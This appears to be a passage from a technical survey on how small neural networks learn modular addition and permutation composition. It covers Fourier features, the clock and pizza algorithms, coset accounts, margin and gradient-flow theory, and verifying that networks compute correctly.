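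In the table below, the second column gives the calculated height of the wave in $2\theta$ for $R=1$. The other columns give the measurements by He and colleagues.

| Activation at test time | Height of the wave in $2\theta$ | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, as trained | 0.21 | 1.000 | 0.00000001 |
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.42 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| $x^2$ | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| $x^4$ | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.00003 |
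| $x^8$ | 0.44 | 1.000 | 0.051 |
| $e^x$ | 0.27 | 1.000 | 0.0007 |
| $\log(1+e^{2x})$ | 0.22 | 1.000 | 0.0012 |
| $x$ | 0 | 0.041 | 4.246 |
| $x^3$ | 0 | 0.036 | 3.891 |

Every function that produces a wave in $2\theta$ keeps all 529 answers correct. The two functions that don't produce one do no better than guessing, which would be right for 1 pair in 23, or 0.043.

The higher loss for $x^8$ probably comes from the factor $R$, which this activation raises to the eighth power. For any pair, $R$ is large at some frequencies and small at others, and a high power exaggerates the difference. If we count frequencies the way $N_{\text{eff}}$ counts units, a typical pair relies on about four of the eleven frequencies with $x^8$, compared with about seven with squaring.

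The failure with $x^3$ is informative because cubing combines the two numbers, and a unit whose weights contain waves of frequencies $k$ and $2k$ could use it to produce a wave in $m+n$. The trained weights cannot produce such a wave by cubing, as the construction predicts. The failure with $x$ is not informative, since no network of this shape can add without a nonlinear activation.

The objection about unusual values also mostly doesn't apply to the successes. An intervention may break a network for an irrelevant reason, but it is hard to see how a network could keep every answer by accident when its hidden values change this much.

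But the test does not establish that the weights are cosines. Square waves with the right phases would also produce a wave in $2\theta$, so other constructions that rely on that wave would pass too. He and colleagues trained this network on all 529 pairs, so the swap shows only how it computes answers it was trained on. To find out whether a network computes answers to unseen pairs the same way, one would have to repeat the swap on a network trained with some pairs held out.

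### Thinning out frequencies and phases

The construction also predicts that a network gets worse when it lacks some of its frequencies or phases, as He and colleagues found with their networks of 128 constructed units. They tested every possible set of frequencies of a given size. With eight frequencies, the average loss was 0.00000003, but the standard deviation was more than three times that, so a few sets must be much worse than the rest.

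These networks were constructed from the formula, so the results show what the formula requires. Deleting the corresponding units from a trained network would test whether it has the same requirements.

For a network with squaring and shared input weights, the formula also predicts which input pairs should be most affected by deleting a given frequency. On the scale where the right answer's logit is 10.5 for $p=23$, frequency $k$ contributes $2\cos^2(\pi k(m-n)/p)$ to that logit for inputs $m$ and $n$. For inputs 3 and 5, the contribution is 1.96 at frequency 11 and 0.01 at frequency 6. Deleting all units of frequency 11 should therefore lower the logit by nearly a fifth, while deleting those of frequency 6 should hardly change it. The order can be reversed for other differences between the inputs, and a general loss of capacity would not produce this pattern.

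One could test the phases in a similar way by keeping only the units whose input phases lie between 0 and $0.4\pi$, a fifth of the circle and so about 100 of 512 units. According to the construction, this network should fail because the unwanted waves no longer cancel. A random selection of the same size should still get most pairs right. Comparing the two networks would show whether the spread of the phases matters, independently of the number of units.

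### Giving the features to another learner

If periodic features are what makes addition learnable, they should also help a learner that has no hidden units and does not use gradient descent. Mallinar and colleagues tested this with kernel machines. A kernel machine compares a new input with every training example using a fixed similarity measure, the kernel, and predicts from a weighted sum of those similarities. The weights come from solving a system of linear equations.

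A standard kernel machine cannot do modular addition from one-hot inputs, which show only whether two pairs share a number. Mallinar and colleagues therefore used a recursive feature machine. After each fit, this method measures what the predictor is sensitive to, transforms the inputs accordingly, and fits again.

It measures that sensitivity with the average gradient outer product (AGOP). For a predictor with outputs $f_q$ and $n$ training examples, this is a table with the entries

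$$G_{ij}=\frac1n\sum_{\text{examples}}\ \sum_q \frac{\partial f_q}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial f_q}{\partial x_j}.$$

The derivative $\partial f_q/\partial x_i$ measures how much output $q$ changes when place $i$ of the input changes slightly. The table's entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is large and positive if changes at places $i$ and $j$ tend to affect the outputs in the same way. When the input is two one-hot numbers, the table has $2p$ rows and $2p$ columns.

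For $p=61$, test accuracy stayed near zero for the first several rounds and then jumped to 100 per cent, although every round fitted the training pairs perfectly. By the end, the part of the feature table that pairs first numbers with second numbers had become nearly circulant. In a circulant matrix, each row is a copy of the row above, shifted one place to the right and wrapped around:

```
3 1 4 2
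2 3 1 4
4 2 3 1
1 4 2 3
```

Mallinar and colleagues also use "circulant" for matrices whose rows shift to the left. Multiplying a wave by a circulant matrix whose rows shift to the right changes the wave's height and phase but not its frequency, so the matrix acts on each frequency separately.

They then skipped feature learning. They filled one column of a matrix with random numbers between 0 and 1, shifted it to make the other columns, built a feature table from the result and used it to transform the one-hot inputs. A standard kernel machine trained on the transformed inputs learned modular addition, and did better than the recursive machine that found its own features. The same method worked for multiplication once they put the matrix into logarithm order.

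Random circulant features also helped ordinary neural networks with squaring activations. Trained on 17.5 per cent of the pairs, about 650 examples, these networks reached 100 per cent test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data. Networks with plain one-hot inputs had not reached that accuracy after 3,000 passes.

These experiments show that circulant features are enough to make the task easy for quite different learners. But they test a much looser property than Gromov's formula. A random circulant matrix contains all frequencies at random strengths, and the experiments involve no phase condition because the new learner finds its own output weights. The transformation also builds in the fact that the numbers form a ring, which is a large part of what a network has to discover. Shuffling the entries of the random matrix would be a good control, because it would keep the same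 values but destroy the ring structure.

Success with another learner also doesn't prove that the original network uses such features. The AGOP can help test this, because it depends on the network's outputs. If the later weights removed a frequency present in the first layer, that frequency would appear in a table made from the first layer's weights but not in the AGOP. For a squaring network trained on addition, Mallinar and colleagues compared such a table with the square root of the AGOP and found a correlation of 0.955. Most of the structure in the first layer's weights therefore affects the outputs.

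They also prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features carries out modular addition exactly by multiplying Fourier components. The proof assumes that the machine has seen every pair and that it uses a different feature table for each answer, but neither was true in the experiments. The explanation for why random circulant features let a learner generalise from a fraction of the pairs remains a conjecture.

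## Telling rival constructions apart

The waves in a trained network's weights match Gromov's formula, but they also match other formulas. A match, however close, favours one construction over another only where the two predict different patterns.

Nearly every proposed construction for modular addition has periodic weights. Researchers have therefore looked for finer differences, and they disagree about what they found.

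### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 59. These networks turn each number into a list of learned values, its embedding. For each frequency $k$ that a network uses, part of the embedding places the number $m$ on a circle at the angle $wm$, where $w=2\pi k/59$. The two algorithms in the title both start from these circles but differ in how they compute the sum from two points.

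The clock adds the two angles. This requires multiplying values from one embedding by values from the other:

$$\cos w(m+n)=\cos wm\,\cos wn-\sin wm\,\sin wn .$$

On an ordinary clock face, 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

The pizza averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(m-n)}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\frac{w(m+n)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(m+n)}{2}\Bigr),$$

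so it lies on a line through the centre at half the summed angle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees again. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. ReLU units can produce absolute values, so the pizza never has to multiply one input by the other.

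For a single frequency, the logits of answer $q$ are

$$\text{clock: }\cos w(m+n-q),\qquad \text{pizza: }\Bigl|\cos\frac{w(m-n)}{2}\Bigr|\cos w(m+n-q).$$

Because of the extra factor, the pizza method can't distinguish the sums of pairs that are opposite each other on the clock face. For example, 1 and 7 have the centre as their midpoint, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The trained pizza network had additional circles with twice the frequency, which help with such pairs. Doubling the angles of 1 and 7 puts both at 60 degrees, directly opposite 8 o'clock, and negative output weights then point to 8, the correct sum. In these additional circles, the input has frequency $2k$ and the output has frequency $k$, so a researcher who expects the two to agree would count them as a mismatch.

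Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $m-n$, relative to how much it varies over all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference determines the logit, as in the pizza algorithm, and higher in the clock algorithm. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a logit responds in the same way to small changes in either embedding. The score is 1 for the pizza algorithm, where only the sum of the embeddings matters, whereas in the clock algorithm the response to one embedding depends on the other.

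They applied both measures to a transformer with ordinary attention and to one with constant attention. Attention determines how much information each position in a transformer takes from the others. When it is constant, the network adds the two embeddings.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They then removed all but one circle from the embeddings. The network with constant attention failed when the inputs differed by particular amounts, as the pizza formula predicts. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

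In the constant-attention network with one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. The clock formula would explain about 80 per cent even if the pizza formula were exactly right, because both contain the same wave in $m+n-q$. A researcher who had only the clock formula might have mistaken its 75 per cent for a near-success and accepted it.

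When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously, the networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, with some hybrids in between. These results cover only networks whose embeddings form nearly perfect circles. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, 34 per cent of those with one layer met that criterion, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

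### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded a clock model and a pizza model that Zhong and colleagues published. For all hidden units of one frequency, they recorded the values going into the activation function on each of the 3,481 pairs. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most.

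In both models, two directions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variance, and the points formed the same filled disc. This disc consists of the midpoints that the pizza algorithm computes, so the hidden units of the model that supposedly used the clock algorithm were also receiving these midpoints.

In networks that join the two embeddings end to end, by contrast, four directions each accounted for about 25 per cent of the variance, and the points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for each input.

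The two shapes follow from the phases. Suppose a hidden unit receives $\cos(wm+a)+\cos(wn+b)$. If $a=b$, this equals

$$\cos a\,(\cos wm+\cos wn)-\sin a\,(\sin wm+\sin wn).$$

Every unit of that frequency is then a mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of the disc. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently from unit to unit, the mixture needs $\cos wm$, $\sin wm$, $\cos wn$ and $\sin wn$ separately, which are the four coordinates of the torus.

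When the phases $a$ and $b$ differ by an angle $\delta$, a fraction $\cos^2(\delta/2)$ of the unit's variance lies in the disc's two directions. If the phases are independent, this fraction averages one half, or a quarter for each of the four directions. A share of over 99 per cent means the phases typically differ by less than about 12 degrees.

Gromov's standard network, with separate weights and independent phases, therefore has a torus. The network of He and colleagues, in which the inputs share weights, has a disc. The three constructions compare as follows:

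| Construction | What the hidden units receive | Does the right answer's logit depend on $m-n$? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | waves in $m+n$ | no |
| Pizza, or disc | waves in $m$ and $n$ with equal phases | yes |
| Torus | waves in $m$ and $n$ with independent phases | no |

A logit that does not depend on the difference between the inputs is evidence against the pizza algorithm, but it does not establish that the network uses the clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with joined embeddings and no attention fall at the clock end of both measures. In their view, the measures only detect whether the two input phases differ.

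Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four kinds and found the pair of inputs to which each hidden unit responds most. If a unit's phases are equal, this pair has $m=n$. In both kinds of transformer, most units' pairs were close to the line $m=n$. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the distributions of these pairs in the two kinds of transformer were about 0.03 apart, and each was at least 0.17 away from those in the networks with joined embeddings. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice.

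This result is more informative for networks with ordinary attention, which could have multiplied the inputs but apparently did so very little. With constant attention, the hidden units receive little besides the sum of the two embeddings, so circular embeddings make a disc almost inevitable.

Zhong and colleagues could make several replies. In their appendix, they define the pizza by its output pattern, not by the circuit that computes it. By that definition, a disc in the hidden layer does not make a network a pizza if its logits hardly depend on $m-n$. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the old measures over every combination of inputs and answer, gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between the two kinds of transformer, although some individual networks overlapped. And in the transformers with ordinary attention, some hidden units also received a wave in $m+n$, which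 is what a clock would supply.

The two sets of results still conflict on one point. Halving the input to a ReLU halves its output, so without bias terms a disc unit's output, and therefore its contribution to the logits, is proportional to $|\cos(w(m-n)/2)|$. Averaging over several frequencies could hide this dependence on $m-n$, but Zhong and colleagues found no such dependence even with a single circle left. Perhaps the few units with a wave in $m+n$ affect the logits more than their share of the variance suggests, or perhaps attention affects the logits by a path that bypasses the hidden units. One could test this by removing the waves in $m+n$ from the hidden units' inputs and checking whether the logits then shrink where $|\cos(w(m-n)/2)|$ is near zero, as the pizza algorithm predicts.

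### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues try to settle the matter by describing both algorithms at a higher level. They start with the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a sum with a large modulus into sums with smaller ones. Since 15 is 3 × 5, the remainders of a sum modulo 3 and modulo 5 determine the sum modulo 15. If these are 2 and 3, the sum must be 8. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, such as 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 for remainder 2 modulo 3. A wave of frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so it has the same height at all five of these numbers.

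A prime modulus has no such factors, but each wave still roughly sorts the numbers. For $p=7$, the wave of frequency 2 and phase 0 is positive at 0, 3 and 4, and the wave of frequency 1 is positive at 0, 1 and 6. Only 0 is on both lists. McCracken and colleagues call lists like these approximate cosets. A network adds waves instead of comparing lists, but the effect is similar, because only the right answer has a high value at every frequency.

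They prove that a first-layer ReLU unit with single-frequency cosine weights responds only on approximate cosets, and that units in later layers respond on combinations of these cosets. On this view, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They compare it to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a program stores its list of places to visit in a queue or another structure.

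The weakness of this account is that cosine features automatically produce approximate cosets. Any cosine is positive on a run of neighbours once the numbers are ordered along its wave, so finding these runs adds no evidence beyond a good cosine fit. The account also makes a separate prediction, that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. But it can't distinguish the clock and pizza constructions, because it covers both.

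Whether the rival constructions count as one algorithm depends on what we want to predict. The higher-level description is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network needs. To predict which pairs the network will get wrong after some frequencies are removed, we need to know whether it shares the pizza construction's weakness on certain pairs.

### Permutations of three objects

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a row of objects. Three objects A, B and C have six permutations, including the one that changes nothing. Carrying out two permutations in a row has the same effect as a single permutation, which the network has to name when given the two. The order of the two matters, unlike in addition.

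A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. For three objects there are three basic ones:

- The trivial representation gives every permutation the number 1.
- The sign representation gives 1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number.
- The standard representation puts A, B and C at the corners of an equilateral triangle and uses the 2 by 2 matrix of the rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way.

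For addition modulo $p$, the matrix for $m$ is a rotation by the angle $wm$, and its entries are the familiar waves.

In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that networks use these matrices as the clock uses its angles. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them and gives the highest logit to the answer whose matrix fits the product. If so, one method would work for every group (a set of operations that can be combined and undone).

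Stander, Yu and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), instead explained networks for permutations with cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. The two permutations that leave the first place alone, ABC and ACB, form one. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same further permutation gives a coset. Doing this on one side groups the permutations by which object ends up first:

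ABC, ACB | BAC, BCA | CAB, CBA

Doing it on the other side groups them by where A ends up:

ABC, ACB | BAC, CAB | BCA, CBA

These groupings are enough to combine permutations. If the first permutation moves A to place 2, and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 3, then together they move A to place 3. A pair of hidden ReLU units can check whether the place where the first permutation puts A is the one that the second moves to place 3. Each possible place gets its own number, with a plus sign for one input and a minus sign for the other, so the sum is zero exactly when the two places match. The two units, with opposite signs, can compute the absolute value of this sum. Whenever it is above zero, the network can lower the logits of all answers that move A to place 3. McCracken and colleagues think the work on cosets refutes the claim that networks use matrix multiplication for every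 group.

The usual measurements have trouble separating the two accounts. Here are possible input weights for two hidden units, one weight for each permutation:

| | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Unit 2 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.17 | −0.77 | −0.17 | −0.94 |

Each row is a weighted sum of the four matrix entries in the standard representation, so a Fourier analysis for this group would assign 100 per cent of both patterns to that representation. But unit 1 has the same weight for all permutations that put the same object first, so its pattern is constant on cosets, while unit 2's pattern is not. Counting distinct values can therefore distinguish the two patterns. With five objects, for example, a pattern that depends only on which object comes first has at most five distinct values across the 120 permutations.

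Interventions on whole representations have the same limitation. In one network for permutations of five objects, Chughtai and colleagues identified the sign and standard representations as the important ones. Keeping only those two lowered the test loss from $9.4\times10^{-8}$ to $1.7\times10^{-11}$, and removing them raised it to about 21. We would expect the same effects from a coset circuit of the kind described here, because its patterns lie within these representations.

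The logits of that network are harder to reconcile with matrix multiplication. The two representations accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variance in the input weights, but the logits predicted from them explained only 59 per cent of the variance in the actual logits. For addition modulo 113, the predicted logits explained 95 to 98 per cent.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. The table of weights suggests why they can be combined. Unit 1 is a special case of a pattern from the standard representation, in which the pattern depends on only one corner of the triangle. The representation determines the space the patterns lie in, and the cosets pick out particular patterns within it.

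The two accounts coincide for the sign representation, because the even and the odd permutations are cosets. With more than four objects, the even permutations are the only normal subgroup, apart from the trivial cases. The left and right cosets of a normal subgroup are the same, and the cosets of two permutations determine the coset of their product. For example, an even permutation followed by an odd one always gives an odd one. For other subgroups, a network has to pair one kind of coset in the first input with the other kind in the second, so it cannot simply treat cosets like the remainders in the Chinese remainder theorem.

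McCracken and colleagues argue that approximate cosets cover permutations as well as addition, but their proofs concern addition and they present the rest as a conjecture. The results of Chughtai and colleagues offer slight evidence that networks use exact cosets when these are available. They trained four networks on addition modulo 118, which is 2 × 59, and two of them used the wave that separates even from odd numbers. If each network's three to five waves were chosen at random, two or more networks would include this one only about 1 time in 40. But four networks is a small sample, and the other two worked without this wave.

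### What training should prefer

When several constructions solve a task, we may be able to use a theory of training to predict which one a network will learn. Morwani and colleagues, in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (2023), look for the weights that give the largest margin for their size. They prove that single-frequency waves like Gromov's, with every frequency present, achieve this margin.

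A simpler calculation with the average margin shows where the waves come from. Take one squaring unit with separate input weights. For each pair, subtract the mean of its contributions to all logits from its contribution to the right answer's logit, and add up the results. The total is

$$\frac{p^2}{2}\sum_k \alpha_k\,\beta_k\,\gamma_k\cos\delta_k ,$$

where $\alpha_k$, $\beta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ are the heights of the waves of frequency $k$ in the two input patterns and the output pattern, and $\delta_k$ is the phase residual. The squares $U^2$ and $V^2$ drop out because each depends on only one of the inputs.

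The phase condition follows because the cosine is largest at $\delta_k=0$. The single frequency follows from the product of three heights. If a unit splits its weights equally between two frequencies without changing their total size, each height falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so each product falls to 35 per cent of its single-frequency value. Together, the two products give only 71 per cent of what one frequency would give.

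The frequencies the units use affect the smallest margin but not the average margin. For $p=23$, if the unwanted waves cancel, a network that divides the total height of its useful waves equally among all 11 frequencies has a smallest margin 28 times as large as one that puts it all into a single frequency.

As He and colleagues point out, this theory uses a non-standard measure of weight size, which sums the cubes of the units' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay sums squares. This matters because doubling all of a unit's weights multiplies its contribution to the output by eight, so a limit on the sum of squares would favor putting all the weight into one large unit. The theory also fits other architectures less well. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues found that adding a second hidden layer or learned embeddings makes networks use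 far fewer frequencies than the one-layer theory predicts.

Another approach, used by He and colleagues, is to follow the weights during training. They use gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their squaring network has shared input weights and starts with very small weights. At first, it gives all answers nearly the same probability. Lowering the loss is then the same as raising the average margin, so the two theories agree about this stage.

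While the weights are small, each frequency in each unit changes independently of the others. If $\alpha$ is the height of its input wave, $\gamma$ the height of its output wave and $\delta$ its phase residual, then

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=2p\,\alpha\gamma\cos\delta,\qquad \frac{d\gamma}{dt}=p\,\alpha^2\cos\delta,\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}=-p\Bigl(4\gamma+\frac{\alpha^2}{\gamma}\Bigr)\sin\delta .$$

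(He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but their equations for the separate phases give a plus.) The last equation pushes the residual towards 0 from either side. The first two make the waves grow, fastest when the residual is small. The quantity $\alpha^2\gamma\sin\delta$ stays constant, so by the time $\alpha^2\gamma$ has grown tenfold, a residual that started at 90 degrees has shrunk to about 6 degrees.

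Growth also speeds up as the waves get higher, so one frequency can come to dominate. Suppose a unit contains two frequencies, both with a residual of 0 and with $\alpha=\sqrt2\,\gamma$, and one starts with waves 10 per cent higher. When its waves have grown a hundredfold, the other's have grown only tenfold.

These results assume squaring, training on all pairs and very small initial weights, and they cover only the early part of training. The main theorems also assume that each unit starts with a single frequency, although a further result covers competition between several. Shared weights make the two input phases equal in every unit, so this network can only have a disc, and the theory doesn't predict whether a network capable of both would learn a disc or a torus. Because the units develop separately at this stage, the theory also doesn't explain the small groups of units with exactly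 cancelling phases that Tian found after training with weight decay.

Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, study a more general problem. One of their targets, the identity tensor, is a close relative of modular addition. It is a three-dimensional table with ones where all three indices are equal and zeros elsewhere, and it resembles Tian's conditions on products of three Fourier coefficients. Yarotsky and colleagues train with squared error from random initial weights and let the table and the number of units become very large.

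They find that the course of training depends on how the table's size, the number of units and the size of the initial weights grow relative to one another. In one regime, learning becomes linear in the weights and no features form. In another, the initial weights are so large that training mostly shrinks the model's initial output, and the target has almost no influence. We should therefore expect periodic features only for some widths and initial weight sizes. This work tracks the average loss, which is not enough to determine which of several exact constructions a network has reached.

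### Same function, different representation

Networks that compute exactly the same function can have very different hidden layers. For example, a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output can multiply its input by 6 using weights of 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair whose product is 6. Switching between these pairs changes the hidden unit's value for any nonzero input without changing the output.

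Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out exactly how the hidden values of a two-layer linear network of any size can change while its outputs stay the same. If the weight matrices are $W_1$ and $W_2$, the network computes $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the weights $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$ give the same output, but the hidden values become $QW_1x$ instead of $W_1x$. In one example, they arranged the hidden values of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing any output.

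The freedom nearly disappears if the sum of the squared weights has to be as small as possible. The hidden layer is then fixed except for rotations and reflections, and the training data determine how similar the hidden representations of any two items are. In the small example, the weights must be both $\sqrt6$ or both $-\sqrt6$. Their squares add up to 12, compared with 13 for the weights 2 and 3 and 37 for 1 and 6.

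Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights favours solutions whose hidden layer reflects the task. Neither low error on new examples nor robustness to noise in the inputs forces a network into such a solution. There is therefore reason to expect two networks to develop the same patterns when they are trained with weight decay or similar pressures, but not merely because both give correct answers.

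They have no complete description of the solutions for ReLU networks, but they show that much of the freedom remains. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden values for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predictions on the training set.

A squaring network for modular addition has less freedom than a linear one, because one generally cannot mix the hidden values with a matrix $Q$ and still obtain them by squaring. But one can still add hidden units with any input weights, as Braun and colleagues do for ReLU networks, as long as their output weights are zero. For example, a network of 500 units that has only memorised its examples for $p=97$ might have jagged input patterns and an average IPR of 0.04. Adding 5,000 units with perfect cosines as input weights and zero output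 weights would raise that average to 0.91 without changing any of the network's answers. Weight decay would shrink the added units away, since they don't lower the loss, and they would not affect a score that included the output weights.

Two constructions can also have exactly the same hidden values but compute different functions. Gromov's constructed networks for addition and subtraction, for example, can differ only in their output phases.

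## How exact the learned computation is

A network trained to add modulo 97 can be exact in three senses:

- **Correct on every pair:** the right answer has the highest logit for all 9,409 pairs.
- **Equal to the indicator:** after a common rescaling, the logits are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96.
- **Valid beyond its inputs:** the rule also holds for numbers that the network has no way of receiving.

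A network can be correct on every pair and still be far from the indicator, as with Gromov's constructed weights. If we rescale the logits so that the right answer scores 1 on average, the noise on each logit has variance $4/N$, so at 500 units the mean squared error is about 0.008. That is only about a fifth lower than the error of a network that outputs 0 for everything, which is 1/97, or 0.0103. Most of the error is noise spread over the 96 wrong answers, which doesn't matter as long as none of them scores higher than the right one.

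A network with random phases would need about 39,000 units to reduce the error to 1 per cent of the do-nothing level. With phases chosen by hand, 288 units match the indicator exactly, apart from rounding. Trained networks fall between the two. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* reports a test error of 0.00017 for a network of 5,000 units on $(2n_1+3n_2)^4$ modulo 97. Random phases at that width would give an error of 0.0008 even on plain addition.

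Unlike the formula, a one-hot network can't handle inputs that never appeared in training. Suppose we leave out of training every pair whose first number is 5. The weights $U_{k5}$ then only receive 0 as input, so the training examples never adjust them. The network will fail on pairs that start with 5, however clean the waves in its other weights are. A researcher who has recognised the waves can repair the network by hand, by fitting a cosine to the other 96 weights of each unit and setting the weight for 5 to the cosine's value there.

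### What inspection adds to a complete check

For $p=97$ and 500 hidden units, running the network on every pair takes about 460 million multiplications, or about a second on an ordinary computer. This run shows whether the network is correct on every pair, and inspecting the weights cannot make that result more certain. The run also gives the smallest margin, which is more informative than the accuracy.

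Inspection helps with other questions, such as what will happen if someone removes a frequency or changes the activation function. It may also replace the complete check when that requires too much compute. At a fixed width, the compute required grows with the cube of $p$, so the check takes about a million times more compute for $p$ near 10,000 than for $p$ near 100.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluating a layer on every input doesn't explain it at all, because the resulting description is as large as the function itself. They also fault Gromov for showing only that his trained weights have roughly a single frequency. They overlook his histograms of the phase residuals, but neither the histograms nor the frequency result limits how much the leftover weights could change an answer, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence.

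### How many frequencies give a safe margin

McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies a network needs for a given margin. They model the logit of an answer that is off by $d$ as a sum of $m$ waves of height 1,

$$h(d)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\cos\frac{2\pi f_\ell d}{n},$$

where $n$ is the modulus and the frequencies $f_\ell$ are random. The right answer has $d=0$ and scores $m$. The question is how large $m$ must be for every wrong answer to score at least $\delta m$ less, with probability $\rho$. Their theorem requires

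$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $n=113$, a success probability of 0.9 and a margin of one tenth of the maximum, the numerator is $9.45+3.22=12.67$ and the denominator is $3.45-1=2.45$. The result is 5.18, so six frequencies are enough. For $n=1{,}000$ the formula gives seven, and for $n=1{,}000{,}000$ it gives 13.

The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with $n$ because a wrong answer can score nearly as high as the right one only if all $m$ waves are near their peaks. The chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of frequencies, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to $n$.

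The proof is heuristic. It assumes all the waves have the same height and replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak. It also uses Stirling's approximation for factorials, which is crude for such small $m$. Without that last step, the same calculation gives a 3 per cent chance of failure with five frequencies and 11 per cent with four, so the theorem overestimates the number of frequencies needed by about one in this example.

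This agrees well with the transformers of Nanda and colleagues, which added modulo 113 with three to five key frequencies. Their main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five waves have equal heights, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.59. The margin is 48 per cent of the maximum score, far more than the required tenth.

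McCracken and colleagues also trained networks with learned embeddings on a wide range of prime and composite moduli, and found that a logarithmic curve fits the number of frequencies very well. Networks with a single frequency were rare and appeared only at extreme training settings. However, the theorem doesn't predict how many frequencies a given network will use. Gromov's standard network, for example, uses all of them. The theorem also doesn't specify how many hidden units each frequency needs, which McCracken and colleagues leave as an open problem.

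### Turning a match into a guarantee

A close match can prove that a trained network is correct if the constructed network's margin is larger than the difference between the two networks. The constructed network for $p=7$ with 18 hidden units gives the right answer a logit of 9 and every other answer −1.5. If each logit of a trained network is within 5 of the constructed network's, the right answer scores at least 4 and wrong answers at most 3.5, so the trained network gets all 49 pairs right.

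The margin is cheap to find. The logits of this constructed network depend only on $m+n-q$, so the margin is the same for every pair and one pair is enough to compute it. (When the inputs share weights, the false peaks make it vary from pair to pair.)

The hard part is bounding the difference between the networks. Measuring it on every pair would take more computation than checking the answers, so we have to bound it from the weights, without running the inputs. The bound must allow for the worst case, in which all the errors push the same way. Suppose a network has 500 units whose useful waves add up to a gap of 250 between two logits, and each unit's contribution to a logit is off by at most $e$. The two logits could then move towards each other by $1{,}000e$, so the proof works only if $e$ is below 0.25. If the errors were independent and of that size, they would typically change the gap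 by about 8, or 3 per cent, so the network would still answer correctly with errors much larger than the proof allows.

Wu and colleagues used this method on networks that combine pairs of permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations and 14,400 pairs. Their verifier is a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works. It builds an idealised network from the explanation, computes that network's margin, and bounds its distance from the real network for each pair. The share of pairs for which the margin is larger than the bound on the distance is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy. This lower bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be too low to be useful.

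One explanation combines the representation and coset accounts. In it, each circuit uses a small set of vectors that the permutations shuffle among themselves, with one hidden unit for every ordered pair of vectors. The smallest such set that suits the standard representation has five vectors, so the circuit needs 25 units. The idealised network again has the same margin for every input, which makes the verifier faster than a complete check, at an average of 0.75 seconds compared with 2.20.

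The bound was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 trained networks and 0 for most of the rest. A verifier based on the earlier coset explanation gave a bound of 0 for every network, because the possible difference between the idealised and the real network was much larger than the margin.

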